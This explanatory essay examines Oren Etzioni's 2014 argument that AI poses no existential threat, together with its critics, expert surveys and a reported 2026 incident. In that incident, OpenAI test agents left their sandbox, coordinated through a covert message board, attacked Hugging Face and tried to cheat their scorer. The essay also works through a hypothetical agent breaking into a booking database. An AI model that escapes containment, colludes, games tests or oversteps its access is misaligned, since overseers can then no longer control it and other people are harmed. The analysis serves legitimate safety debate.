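# Oren Etzioni's 2014 essay "AI Won't Exterminate Us, It Will Empower Us"

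## What did Etzioni argue in 2014, and whom was he answering?

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni published "AI Won't Exterminate Us, It Will Empower Us" in December 2014 in Backchannel, an online technology magazine. He had been building AI systems since the late 1980s, according to GeekWire's *Agents, OpenAI, deepfakes, and the messy reality of the AI boom* (2026), and had been a professor at the University of Washington. When the essay appeared, he ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (AI2) in Seattle. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen formed the institute in 2014 to concentrate on the benefits of AI and to counter the message that AI could menace the human race, according to the introduction to Scientific American's interview with Etzioni, *AI Is Not out to Get Us* (2016).

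Etzioni was answering warnings that were only weeks old. On 24 October 2014 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, took questions at a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat", as Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported. CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* gives a fuller text of his remarks, in which he also called for "some regulatory oversight", perhaps national and international, and said the line that made headlines: "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon."

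The physicist Stephen Hawking followed in December, telling the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race" (*Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, 2014). He was answering a question about the new software that helped him communicate, which used a basic form of AI, and he said such primitive forms had already proved very useful. He feared a machine that could match people and then redesign itself faster and faster, while humans evolved only slowly.

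Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, had meanwhile published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Brundage (2015) reviewed the book in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, describing it as an exploration of future AI and its risks to human civilization. Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Human-level AI is a lower bar, requiring only that AI can do most intellectual work at least as well as a typical person. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future.

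Bostrom's worry, which the headlines did not quite capture, was that a very capable system, pursuing whatever goal it had, would use all available resources and wipe out humanity as a side effect. That same December, Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies such risks, tried to correct the record in *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, an article for the World Economic Forum. He wrote that the case does not assume that human-level AI is coming soon or that machines will "wake up" and turn malicious. Muehlhauser did not mention Etzioni, but both corrections are relevant to Etzioni's essay.

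### The four claims

The University of Washington's computer science department posted extracts from the essay on 9 December 2014, under the title *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence*. The quotations below come from that post, so this account of the essay is second-hand. Etzioni made four claims in the extracts.

1. The popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy", autonomy being a system's capacity to act without human direction. A smarter machine no more acquires purposes of its own than a calculator does.
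2. AI research is at a very early stage. Programs could not yet read elementary school textbooks or pass science tests for fourth-graders, and much that is easy for a child would stay hard for software "for many years to come".
3. People confuse intelligence with autonomy because they are afraid "of becoming irrelevant in the world".
4. If unjustified fears lead people to constrain AI, humanity could lose advances that would bring great benefits "and even save lives".

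Only the claim about autonomy would remove much of the risk if it were true, but people could still use an obedient machine to do harm or choose to give a clever machine autonomy. Etzioni (2017) recognized this in *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, a lecture at the Stevens Institute of Technology, where he said the horror of AI weapons was a life-or-death decision with no human in the loop: "The intelligence is not the problem. It's the autonomy."

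The early state of the field could only postpone the danger. Etzioni more or less accepted this in the Scientific American interview, where he put existential risks "decades away if not centuries away". He agreed that AI could spell doom for the human race over a thousand years or an indefinite future, saying "Absolutely it's possible." This large concession is hard to square with the view that the fear rests on a simple confusion. It also leaves open when to start preparing. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell (2019), a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the leading AI textbook, imagined that a large asteroid was due to hit the Earth in 2069. He argued that nobody would wait until 2068 to begin work, since nobody could say in advance how long the work would take.

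Fear of irrelevance explains, at most, why people believe in the danger, not whether they are right. Russell quoted another passage, in which Etzioni compared the fear of killer robots with that of the weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms. Russell called the argument ad hominem and added that it would be implausible to call Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener or Marvin Minsky, who all raised concerns, unqualified to discuss AI. The same kind of fear could also lead people to dismiss the danger, so it is poor evidence against either belief. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quoted a suggestion by the researcher Seth Baum that superintelligence threatens people's sense of their own worth, and that some may reject the idea for that reason.

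### What would caution cost?

The claim about lost benefits is different in kind, since the benefits lost by acting on a fear don't show whether the fear is correct. Etzioni also worded the claim as a conditional about "unjustified" fear, and hardly anyone defends constraints based on an unjustified fear. The warning has little force unless a reader already believes, on other grounds, that the fear is baseless.

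Still, Etzioni thought AI could save many lives. In the 2017 lecture, he told the audience that his colleague Eric Horvitz likes to say the absence of AI is already killing people. Etzioni named doctors' errors as the third-leading cause of death in American hospitals and argued that software could catch the mistakes of exhausted staff. He said better driving technology could prevent many of the more than 30,000 highway deaths and close to a million accidents each year. He also hoped that Semantic Scholar, AI2's search engine for research papers, would help find cancer treatments in a literature too large for anyone to read.

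The best-known reply came in 2016, after Etzioni had repeated the point in an article about a survey of AI researchers. He wrote there that "doom-and-gloom predictions" often fail to consider how AI could reduce medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, called this "nonsense". (Allan Dafoe was then a political scientist at Yale.) They answered that engineers who study how a nuclear power station might melt down are not denying the value of cheap electricity, and that this value is no reason to stop working on meltdowns. They also thought the charge did not fit Bostrom, who predicts "a compassionate and jubilant use of humanity's cosmic endowment" if people succeed in controlling AI. Etzioni published a short response on 2 November 2016, but did not address the nuclear comparison.

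Russell later called the argument "precisely backwards". He reasoned that if AI had no potential benefits, nobody would have a reason to pursue the research and there would be nothing to worry about, and that if people fail to control the risks, there will be no benefits. He cited nuclear power itself as evidence, since Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima severely curtailed the industry. Italy gave up nuclear power, and four other European countries announced plans to do the same. From 1991 to 2010, the industry added about a tenth as much net capacity each year as it had just before Chernobyl.

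This refutes the accusation that people who talk about risk have forgotten the benefits, but it doesn't resolve the worry about constraints. The nuclear example even gives that worry some support. If countries gave up more nuclear power than the danger warranted, they went without that electricity because of fear.

So the claim holds only for particular restrictions. A rule that delayed automatic braking would lead to deaths, and one could estimate how many, but a rule confined to research on superintelligence need not delay automatic braking. Etzioni's examples are all of fairly narrow systems, so they are good evidence against broad restrictions on AI but weak evidence against restrictions on the most powerful kind. Musk, in the MIT remarks, had also asked for oversight rather than a halt.

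Etzioni has never opposed every restriction. In 2016, while praising the safety benefits of self-driving technology, he told Scientific American that he was uncomfortable with cars that had no steering wheel or brake pedal. In 2017 he rejected a moratorium on AI, mainly because China and Russia would not wait. But he wanted every AI system to have an "impregnable" off switch and to be required to disclose that it is not human, and he wanted the people who make and operate it to be legally responsible for it. He wanted governments to regulate applications and leave research alone. By 2026 he was arguing for limits on what an AI system can access, in his column *Etzioni on AI* for the Seattle news site GeekWire. In another column that October, Etzioni (2026) reported agreeing with the MIT professor Max Tegmark, a prominent voice on AI risk, that corporate self-regulation won't work.

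Oddly enough, it was Bostrom who worked out the strongest version of the lost-benefits argument. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts from the 170,000 people who die every day, and likens superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. His simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years of life without superintelligence. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

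(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, whenever x is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the same sum would put the limit at one in three.

Bostrom then considers delayed launches, with the risk falling over time as safety research advances, while people go on dying of ordinary causes. Under many sets of assumptions, the best delay is zero or a few years. The longest delays are best when safety research advances at a moderate pace, because a long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast and pointless if it is very slow. He often favours moving quickly to the threshold and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

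Bostrom accepts that AI is dangerous and asks how much risk is worth taking, so his argument, unlike Etzioni's in 2014, does not depend on the fear being unjustified. But he counts only the interests of people now alive. In his forum post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he cautioned that a full judgment would have to include other important factors. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, and anyone who gives weight to that will accept far less risk. The mathematician Olle Häggström read the paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he called "abhorrent" in present circumstances in *Full speed ahead*.

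### The 1994 paper with Daniel Weld

Twenty years before the essay, in *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked how to restrict software agents so that they do no harm while carrying out orders. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal and observes the results of each. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being, which in his stories takes priority over obedience. Weld and Etzioni subtitled the paper "a call to arms" and warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe.

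In their first example, a construction robot is told to fill a pothole. It does, but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. In their second, a "softbot", or software robot, is told to bring disk use below 90%, and does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up.

They proposed two constraints. Under the first, `dont-disturb`, a specified condition that holds when the agent receives its order must still hold after every step of the plan. This constraint overrides the order, so an agent that can free disk space only by destroying valuable files should refuse. The agent does not have to repair violations that existed before it started. Because `dont-disturb` constraints forbid only new violations, an agent can satisfy any set of them by doing nothing, so they can never contradict one another.

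The weaker constraint, `restore`, requires the agent to tidy up after itself. For example, the agent may uncompress a file to search it but must compress it again before it finishes. An order takes precedence over this constraint, so the agent may leave a mess if the goal requires one.

To apply `dont-disturb`, the planning program checks each action before adding it to the plan. If the action threatens a protected condition, the program has four options:

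- It can ignore the threat, if the supposed damage was already present at the start.
- If the damage would occur only in certain circumstances, it can make sure that those circumstances do not arise.
- It can take a further step that makes the action harmless.
- It can drop the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

For the softbot, that means copying the file to tape before deleting it, or leaving it alone. The check takes little computation, and the amount grows only with the number of effects an action has and the length of the constraint. But ruling out actions can force the program to search much longer for a safe plan.

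Weld and Etzioni acknowledged assuming that their agent knows everything relevant about its world, that nothing else changes that world, and that every action has exactly the expected effect. Someone must also write constraints in advance that define what counts as harm, and they asked whether such constraints were the right way to represent it. They also doubted that an agent could follow the other half of Asimov's law, preventing harm that people do to themselves, without becoming extremely annoying.

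In the 2017 lecture, Etzioni retold the disk example with a voice assistant that frees space on his laptop by deleting a dataset that took years to assemble, along with a funding proposal and all its copies. He blamed a lack of common sense, which he called one of the hardest things to give a machine. In both versions, the software has no purposes of its own and does the damage by carrying out a human order.

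## Does an AI need goals of its own to be dangerous?

Etzioni's claim about autonomy rests on the comparison with a calculator, which nobody expects to "start making its own calculations", as he put it in the extracts that UW CSE posted. Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

1. An AI program is a tool, as a calculator is.
2. A tool does not set its own aims.
3. Making a tool more intelligent does not give it aims.
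4. So a more intelligent AI will have no will to harm anyone.

To conclude from this that AI is safe, Etzioni also has to assume that a machine with no will to harm people won't do them serious harm by itself. The main objections are mostly to this assumption rather than to the four numbered steps.

### Three things "autonomy" can mean

Etzioni used the word "autonomy" for three different things a system might do. It might choose its final goals, which it would pursue for their own sake. It might choose the means to a goal that somebody else set. Or it might act without step-by-step instruction.

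In his 2017 lecture, Etzioni drew a two-by-two table of intelligence and autonomy, which he called "orthogonal notions". He put drunk teenagers in one corner, with high autonomy and low intelligence. In the opposite corner he put AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the world champion at Go the year before. He said AlphaGo could choose its moves but could not even decide to play another game. Sorting his examples by the three meanings gives a less tidy picture:

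| Etzioni's example | Chooses final goals | Chooses means | Acts without step-by-step instruction | What he said about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | No | No | No | Won't start its own calculations |
| AlphaGo | No | Yes, its moves | Yes, during a game | "a fancy calculator" |
| Computer virus | No | No | Yes | "potentially very destructive" |
| Voice assistant that clears a hard drive | No | Yes | Yes | Does "a huge amount of harm" |
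| Weapon that launches itself | No | Yes | Yes | "the stuff of nightmares" |
| His seven-year-old | Yes | Yes | Yes | More autonomous than any AI system |

Premises 2 and 3 are plausible if they are about final goals. (Etzioni did not rule out change even in final goals. According to the forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni*, his 2020 list of warning signs included AI that formulates its own learning problems.) The assumption about harm is much more demanding, because it holds only if the machine also cannot pick harmful means, or cannot act on them without a person's approval. A calculator has none of the three kinds of autonomy, so comparing AI to one makes it easy to miss the difference between them.

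Etzioni considered the virus, the voice assistant and the weapon harmful, although none of them has final goals of its own. He blamed autonomy in the cases of the virus and the weapon. But people deliberately build this sort of autonomy into software, and once they build it into an intelligent system, the distinction between intelligence and autonomy is no reason to think that system is safe.

### How a harmless goal can lead to a harmful plan

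Bostrom had already given the main reply in a 2012 paper, "The Superintelligent Will". He argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be malicious or kind. Etzioni could accept that. The problem is Bostrom's other claim, that many different final goals give a capable agent reason to pursue the same instrumental goals, meaning goals that help it reach its final one. A machine built to make paperclips and a machine built to cure malaria would both do better with more money and computing power, and both would fail if somebody switched them off too early. Dafoe and Russell complained in 2016 that Etzioni was not addressing Bostrom's explanation of the danger.

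*Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (Schneier on Security, 2026) gives a small-scale example of the same problem. Someone tells an AI agent to book a flight, the airline's site lists the flight as sold out, and the agent breaks into the booking database to force a reservation.

For example, suppose the traveller has to be in Boston by noon on Friday, and the assistant scores each plan by its percentage chance of success, minus one point for every $20 spent.

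| Plan | Cost | Weaker assistant | Stronger assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the waiting list | $0 | 20% chance, score 20 | 20% chance, score 20 |
| Fly to a nearby city and take a train | $300 | 70% chance, score 55 | 70% chance, score 55 |
| Break into the booking database | $0 | 5% chance, score 5 | 95% chance, score 95 |

The two assistants have the same goal, but the weaker one books the train while the stronger one breaks into the database. The stronger assistant has no ill will towards the airline. Breaking in becomes the best plan once its chance of success exceeds 55%. So even if premise 3 is true and no new aims come with greater intelligence, greater intelligence can still make harm more likely.

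Adding the missing rule to the score would fix this case but not others like it. A 60-point penalty for breaking into a computer would cut the third plan's score to 35, and the train would score highest again. But the stronger assistant might also think of phoning the airline, posing as another passenger and cancelling that person's seat. If this has an 80% chance of working and costs nothing, it scores 80, because no rule penalizes it. Weld and Etzioni had the same problem in 1994, because their safe planner relied on someone listing the harms in advance.

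As long as the assistant only prints its best plan, the traveller can read and reject it. If somebody connects the assistant to software that carries out the plan, reports the result and prompts it for the next step, the assistant becomes an agent, even if its planning hasn't improved.

Etzioni got so tired of flipping between browser windows and following ChatGPT's instructions that he asked it whether it worked for him or he worked for it, GeekWire reported in early 2026. Vercept, a start-up he co-founded, built an agent that reads the screen, finds the buttons and does the task directly. He still described agents as tools: "Power tools, but still tools working on our behalf." People do set the goals, but an agent chooses some of the steps itself, while someone using a power saw chooses every cut.

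### The argument on LessWrong

Readers of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI risk, made much the same reply in December 2014, in the thread *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us*. One commenter imagined someone carelessly telling a general problem solver to make the trains run on time, and the solver trying to exterminate humanity to do it. The commenter added that a "tool AI" is only one programming loop away from being an agent. Another wrote that an autonomous AI doesn't need to create its own final goals to cause disaster, because the goals people give it are enough.

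The thread also compared tools and agents to two classic computer science problems, packing a knapsack and satisfying a list of logical conditions. The problems differ, but a computer can easily convert a solution to one into a solution to the other. By analogy, general intelligence in tool form would soon be followed by the autonomous form.

One participant who was inclined to agree still found these arguments unsatisfying, writing that the link between general intelligence and autonomy "would have to be shown with a lot more rigor". Stories about trains might satisfy somebody who wants permission to believe in the danger, but not somebody like Etzioni, who asks whether the evidence compels belief. Accusing him of motivated reasoning, as another commenter had, would not persuade him either.

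The thread left two such gaps. The trains story shows that somebody could easily turn a problem solver into an agent, but it doesn't show that anybody would, or that the agent would choose extermination. A commenter partly filled the first gap by predicting that general AI would spread to "basically all economic activity", since its owners could copy the code and change the goals as they liked. The agents now on sale bear out much of that business forecast. The second gap is harder to fill. Agents have since done real damage while pursuing ordinary goals, but nothing near extermination.

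### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make a more careful sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They too call AI a tool, but they mean one that people "can and should remain in control of", and they think keeping control requires neither drastic policy nor technical breakthroughs. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its largest economic and social effects to take decades. They predict that as AI advances, controlling it will make up more and more of people's work. They consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

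Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not depend on Etzioni's comparison of AI to a calculator. Their view would hold even if a machine chose its own means, including bad ones, as long as people and organizations kept it in check. Their claim is therefore about institutions, and events can support or undermine it. They say they tried to make predictions that could reveal whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. They also warn that drastic measures, taken because superintelligence might be hard to control, would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

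### The July 2026 incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August.

In each exercise of a test called ExploitGym, people had given an agent the narrow task of exploiting a weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals to measure their full hacking ability. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, though they could reach a shared service for installing software.

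Without being told to, the agents turned the shared service into a message board to contact one another, found a way onto the internet and searched the systems of another company, Hugging Face, for solutions to the test. Roughly 700 agents joined the attack, according to *Agency and Agents* (Mollick, 2026).

Most of the agents already had the answers. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated independently, and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a way to cheat on every exercise within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the cheated answers. Some had read online that the scorer also checked how an agent had found its answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

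The incident fits Bostrom's claim about instrumental goals fairly well. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own exercises and began collecting access, information and credentials because these might be useful to the group. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises (22%), but those made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. Like the assistant with the sold-out flight, the agents mostly looked for other methods when the permitted one didn't seem to work.

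Unlike in the flight example, some agents recognized the rule they were about to break. One noted that its task did not cover Hugging Face and paused, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Others called the attack unethical and refused to take part. The assigned goal therefore doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior. OpenAI also found that elaborate cheating had become more common during an earlier training run, and that the training had reinforced it.

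These events are easy to overdramatize. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a popular account of secret AI "civilizations". Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, reported that the neuroscientist Anil Seth called it "dangerously misleading". Seth still agreed that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things", which is all the reply to Etzioni requires. A commenter on an investigator's post, first published on the blog Planned Obsolescence, suggested that the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task.

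### Rogue AI or human error?

Etzioni was not surprised by the incident. In his August 2026 GeekWire column, he attributed it to what he calls the Murphy's Law of AI: "Anything AI can do wrong, it will do wrong." He had published a longer version of this law in 2018. By the time of the column, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed break-ins during their own tests, and he argued that such incidents do not require superintelligence, only "an imperfect boundary and a scoreboard".

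One of Etzioni's examples was Anthropic's model Claude. To win its exercise, Claude needed an account on a software registry. The account required an email address, and getting the address required a phone number. Claude tried several ways to avoid paying for a number. This is a chain of instrumental goals, though Etzioni did not use the term. By 2026, then, he accepted that an AI can do harm while pursuing a goal that people gave it, as he and Weld had accepted in 1994.

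His remedy is "bounded autonomy", limiting what an agent can access instead of trying to shape its goals. He compares it to a circuit breaker, which works without anyone knowing what caused the surge. The agent still chooses how to pursue its goal, but software outside its control determines which options are available. In the flight example, a perfect boundary would reduce the chance of a successful break-in to zero, however highly the plan would otherwise score.

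Etzioni does not trust alignment, the attempt to give AI the right goals and values, to do this job. He calculates that a model that behaved well 99.9% of the time would still commit thousands of violations a day across millions of tasks. But the same arithmetic applies to an imperfect boundary, and OpenAI's agents got through theirs by exploiting unknown flaws. If a boundary stopped 99.9% of the remaining violations, about one task in a million would end in harm. This is a stronger reason to use both safeguards than to give up on alignment.

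*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that "it's impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do." Etzioni says that the extreme form of a related worry, about off switches, treats AI as omnipotent. The employee's worry doesn't assume omnipotence, since agents would only have to find holes faster than people could close them.

In October, Etzioni debated the incident with Max Tegmark in a New York Post video. According to the summary of *Where I agree with AI ‘doomer’ Max Tegmark* (Etzioni, 2026), they disagreed over whether the breakout was rogue AI or human error. Judging by the column's title and his August argument, Etzioni blamed human error and Tegmark blamed rogue AI.

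Plenty of evidence points to human error. An article in The National Interest (2026) pointed out that people had turned down the safety limits, designed the test environment and supplied the tool that let the agents reach the internet. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI also missed several warning signs. One of its teams had seen both the message board activity and the forbidden internet access in late May. OpenAI later concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face if it had been running.

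These mistakes explain why the agents got out, but not why they tried. OpenAI wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed". It is fair to call the agents "rogue" if the word means only that they exceeded their instructions, but misleading if it means that they had developed a final goal of their own, which the published findings do not establish. The two readings are compatible, and the disagreement matters mainly for what comes next. Careful engineering will fix the problem if carelessness was the whole cause, but if capable agents tend to look for a way out whenever a task is hard enough, the engineering has to keep improving as fast as the agents do.

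The incident is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, but not a decisive one. OpenAI lost control of its agents for days, but Hugging Face's security team detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own systems, which is roughly what institutions should do if AI is a normal technology.

Etzioni and Tegmark both distrusted corporate self-regulation and wanted AI systems to have no more access than their work requires. The philosopher Robert Trumbull (2026), in *An ethicist's take*, drew a similar lesson from the attack, arguing that companies and policymakers should decide in advance what agents may not treat as a tool. How much access an agent needs is harder to settle. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave its agents internet access during tests to measure what they could really do, which Etzioni concedes can't be measured any other way. The institute now says that such access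 must be justified each time.

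## Did AI researchers share his view?

In 2016 most AI researchers shared Etzioni's view that superintelligence was a long way off. He believed they also shared his view of the danger, but his evidence was a survey in which he had asked them only when superintelligence would arrive. When others asked about the danger, most researchers were hopeful, but many of the hopeful ones were also worried.

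### One question for 193 Fellows

In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers honoured for sustained contributions to the field, usually over ten years or more. The survey gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and had a single question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty Fellows (41%) replied, according to *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a summary by the research group AI Impacts. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig (Walsh, 2017, *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*).

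| Answer | Fellows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0 | 0% |
| In the next 10–25 years | 6 | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 54 | 67.5% |
| Never | 20 | 25% |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review on 20 September 2016, under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and treated it as no threat. That covers the last two rows of the table, or 74 of the 80 Fellows (92.5%). Nature World News (2016) also told its readers that the "foreseeable future" meant 25 years. By 2019 the article's headline was milder, with only the claim that AI "Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think".

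The answers don't show that Fellows who considered superintelligence distant also considered it no threat. A Fellow who expected it in 2045 and thought it would kill everyone would have ticked the same box as one who expected it that year and looked forward to it.

The dates are also hard to interpret. Suppose a Fellow gave superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving within 25 years, a 60% chance of arriving later and a 10% chance of never arriving. That Fellow would naturally answer "more than 25 years", and the results would not show the 30% chance. Walsh called the question "rather ambiguous" and thought it very difficult to draw many conclusions from the answers.

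### Dafoe and Russell's reply

Dafoe and Russell replied in the same magazine in November. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, so Etzioni had counted a prominent critic of his position as evidence for it. Bostrom would have fitted in the same category, because he had written that the median estimates in his expert surveys gave too little probability to late arrival dates.

They added that Etzioni could just as easily have chosen the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable", since only a quarter of the Fellows had answered "never". (That would have been an exaggeration too. Someone can think a thing will happen without thinking it inevitable.)

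Their main objection was that Etzioni, unlike Bostrom, had not asked anyone about a threat to humanity. They are right, so the headline is unsupported.

They also anticipated Russell's asteroid argument, writing that by Etzioni's logic people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. In response to those who had answered "never", they noted that the physicist Lord Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

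The climate comparison shows that a risk shouldn't be ignored just because it is far off, but not how much anyone could usefully do about superintelligence in 2016. Climate scientists know a good deal about how the damage happens, while nobody in 2016 knew how to build a superintelligence, so a sceptic could reasonably fear that early safety research would be wasted on the wrong design. But that objection is about the value of early research, which Etzioni had not asked the Fellows about either. The Rutherford story is a warning against certainty, though one famous mistake doesn't show how often eminent scientists make such mistakes.

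Etzioni's opinion was milder than his headline, as his Scientific American interview shows. He and Russell disagreed much more about how urgent the problem was than about whether it existed.

In a friendly published response, Etzioni agreed that people should avoid ad hominem attacks, that scientists should use data to assess claims about AI risk, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He apologized for quoting an anonymous AAAI Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that Bostrom had graciously accepted an apology by email. He defended the article as a source of "unique data" and wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining differences. He did not address Russell's complaint about the use of his answer, or explain how estimates of when superintelligence will arrive could settle whether it would be dangerous.

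### Was Bostrom's survey any better?

Etzioni had complained that Bostrom's main source of data on the arrival of human-level AI was surveys of researchers. In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller had run one of these surveys, which they reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked respondents for the dates by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They then asked them to assume that such machines would exist, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

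| Group | Asked | Replied | Median year for a 50% chance | Mean chance of a bad outcome, including catastrophe | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 | 35% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 | 36% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 | 19% | 6% |
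| 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 | 21% | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2040 | 31% | 18% |

Etzioni had good reason to distrust the bottom row. Of the 170 replies, 115 came from people at conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organized or hosted. The largest group worked on artificial general intelligence (machines with broad abilities like a person's), and people who choose that specialty are likely to think it achievable.

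Walsh had the same suspicion and tested it in early 2017 by asking 200 AI researchers and 101 robotics researchers the question about dates. The median year for a 50% chance was 2061 among the AI researchers and 2065 among the robotics researchers. He also asked 548 readers of a news and opinion website, whose median was 2039. Müller and Bostrom's overall figure of 2040 was much closer to the website readers' median than to the median of either expert group.

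The most-cited authors are harder to dismiss, and their answers support Dafoe and Russell's argument. The group's median estimates were a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050 and a 50% chance that machines would greatly surpass people within 30 years after that. Anyone who held both opinions would have answered "more than 25 years" to Etzioni's question. Yet the same group put the chance of a bad outcome at 21% on average, and more than half of them put it at 15% or higher, according to Dafoe and Russell.

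But "more than half" of 29 people can mean as few as 15, and 71 of the 100 authors never replied. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" and called it a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom worried that other sceptics had stayed away for similar reasons, so they pressed 28 people who had not replied, and three then answered. Their predicted dates were no later overall than the other respondents', but Müller and Bostrom admitted that three people were too few to settle the matter.

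Etzioni's survey had a better sample than Müller and Bostrom's, with nearly three times as many eminent researchers, but its questions were worse. Neither survey could justify a headline about what "the experts" thought of the danger.

### What researchers said in 2016 when someone asked

As early as 1972, Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, polled 67 computer scientists on the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

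In 2016, the year of Etzioni's article, Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, working with Dafoe and others, asked machine learning researchers about timing and harm. They defined human-level performance as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives a median estimate of 40 years until a 50% chance of this. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Nearly half wanted the field to give safety research a higher priority, while 11% thought its priority was already too high.

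The typical respondent agreed with Etzioni on dates but gave a 5% chance of something like extinction, which most readers would not call "no threat". AI Impacts thought it remarkable that any group of scientists would say this about their own project, but allowed that the figure might be only a "misuse of small probabilities". People often write 5% when they mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

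Some of the survey answers bear on Etzioni's claim that fear of AI comes from a confusion about intelligence. The survey asked what people concerned about AI most often misunderstood, and 74 researchers named something. Four said that people wrongly equate intelligence with something else, five that people expect AI to go outside its programming, and eleven that people imagine AI controlling or fighting us. These answers came from at most 20 of the 74 researchers, or 27%. Complaints that people overrate current AI, or underestimate how far it has to go, came up 32 times. Researchers who thought the public was mistaken more often blamed its sense of timing than its idea of intelligence.

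Respondents also disagreed more than the medians suggest. The blog Slate Star Codex pointed out that several were almost certain of strong AI by 2035, while others gave it a 20% chance or less by 2100.

### Surveys published since 2024

AI Impacts repeated its survey in October 2023, almost a year after the release of ChatGPT, and the results appeared in a journal two years later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues, about one in seven of the roughly 20,000 invited. Their combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

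This date depends heavily on how the question was worded. Researchers asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a date 17 years away. Others were asked for the probability by each of several years, and their answers implied 34 years. When the question was about all occupations rather than all tasks, the date moved to 2116. Etzioni could not have detected such differences with his four answer options.

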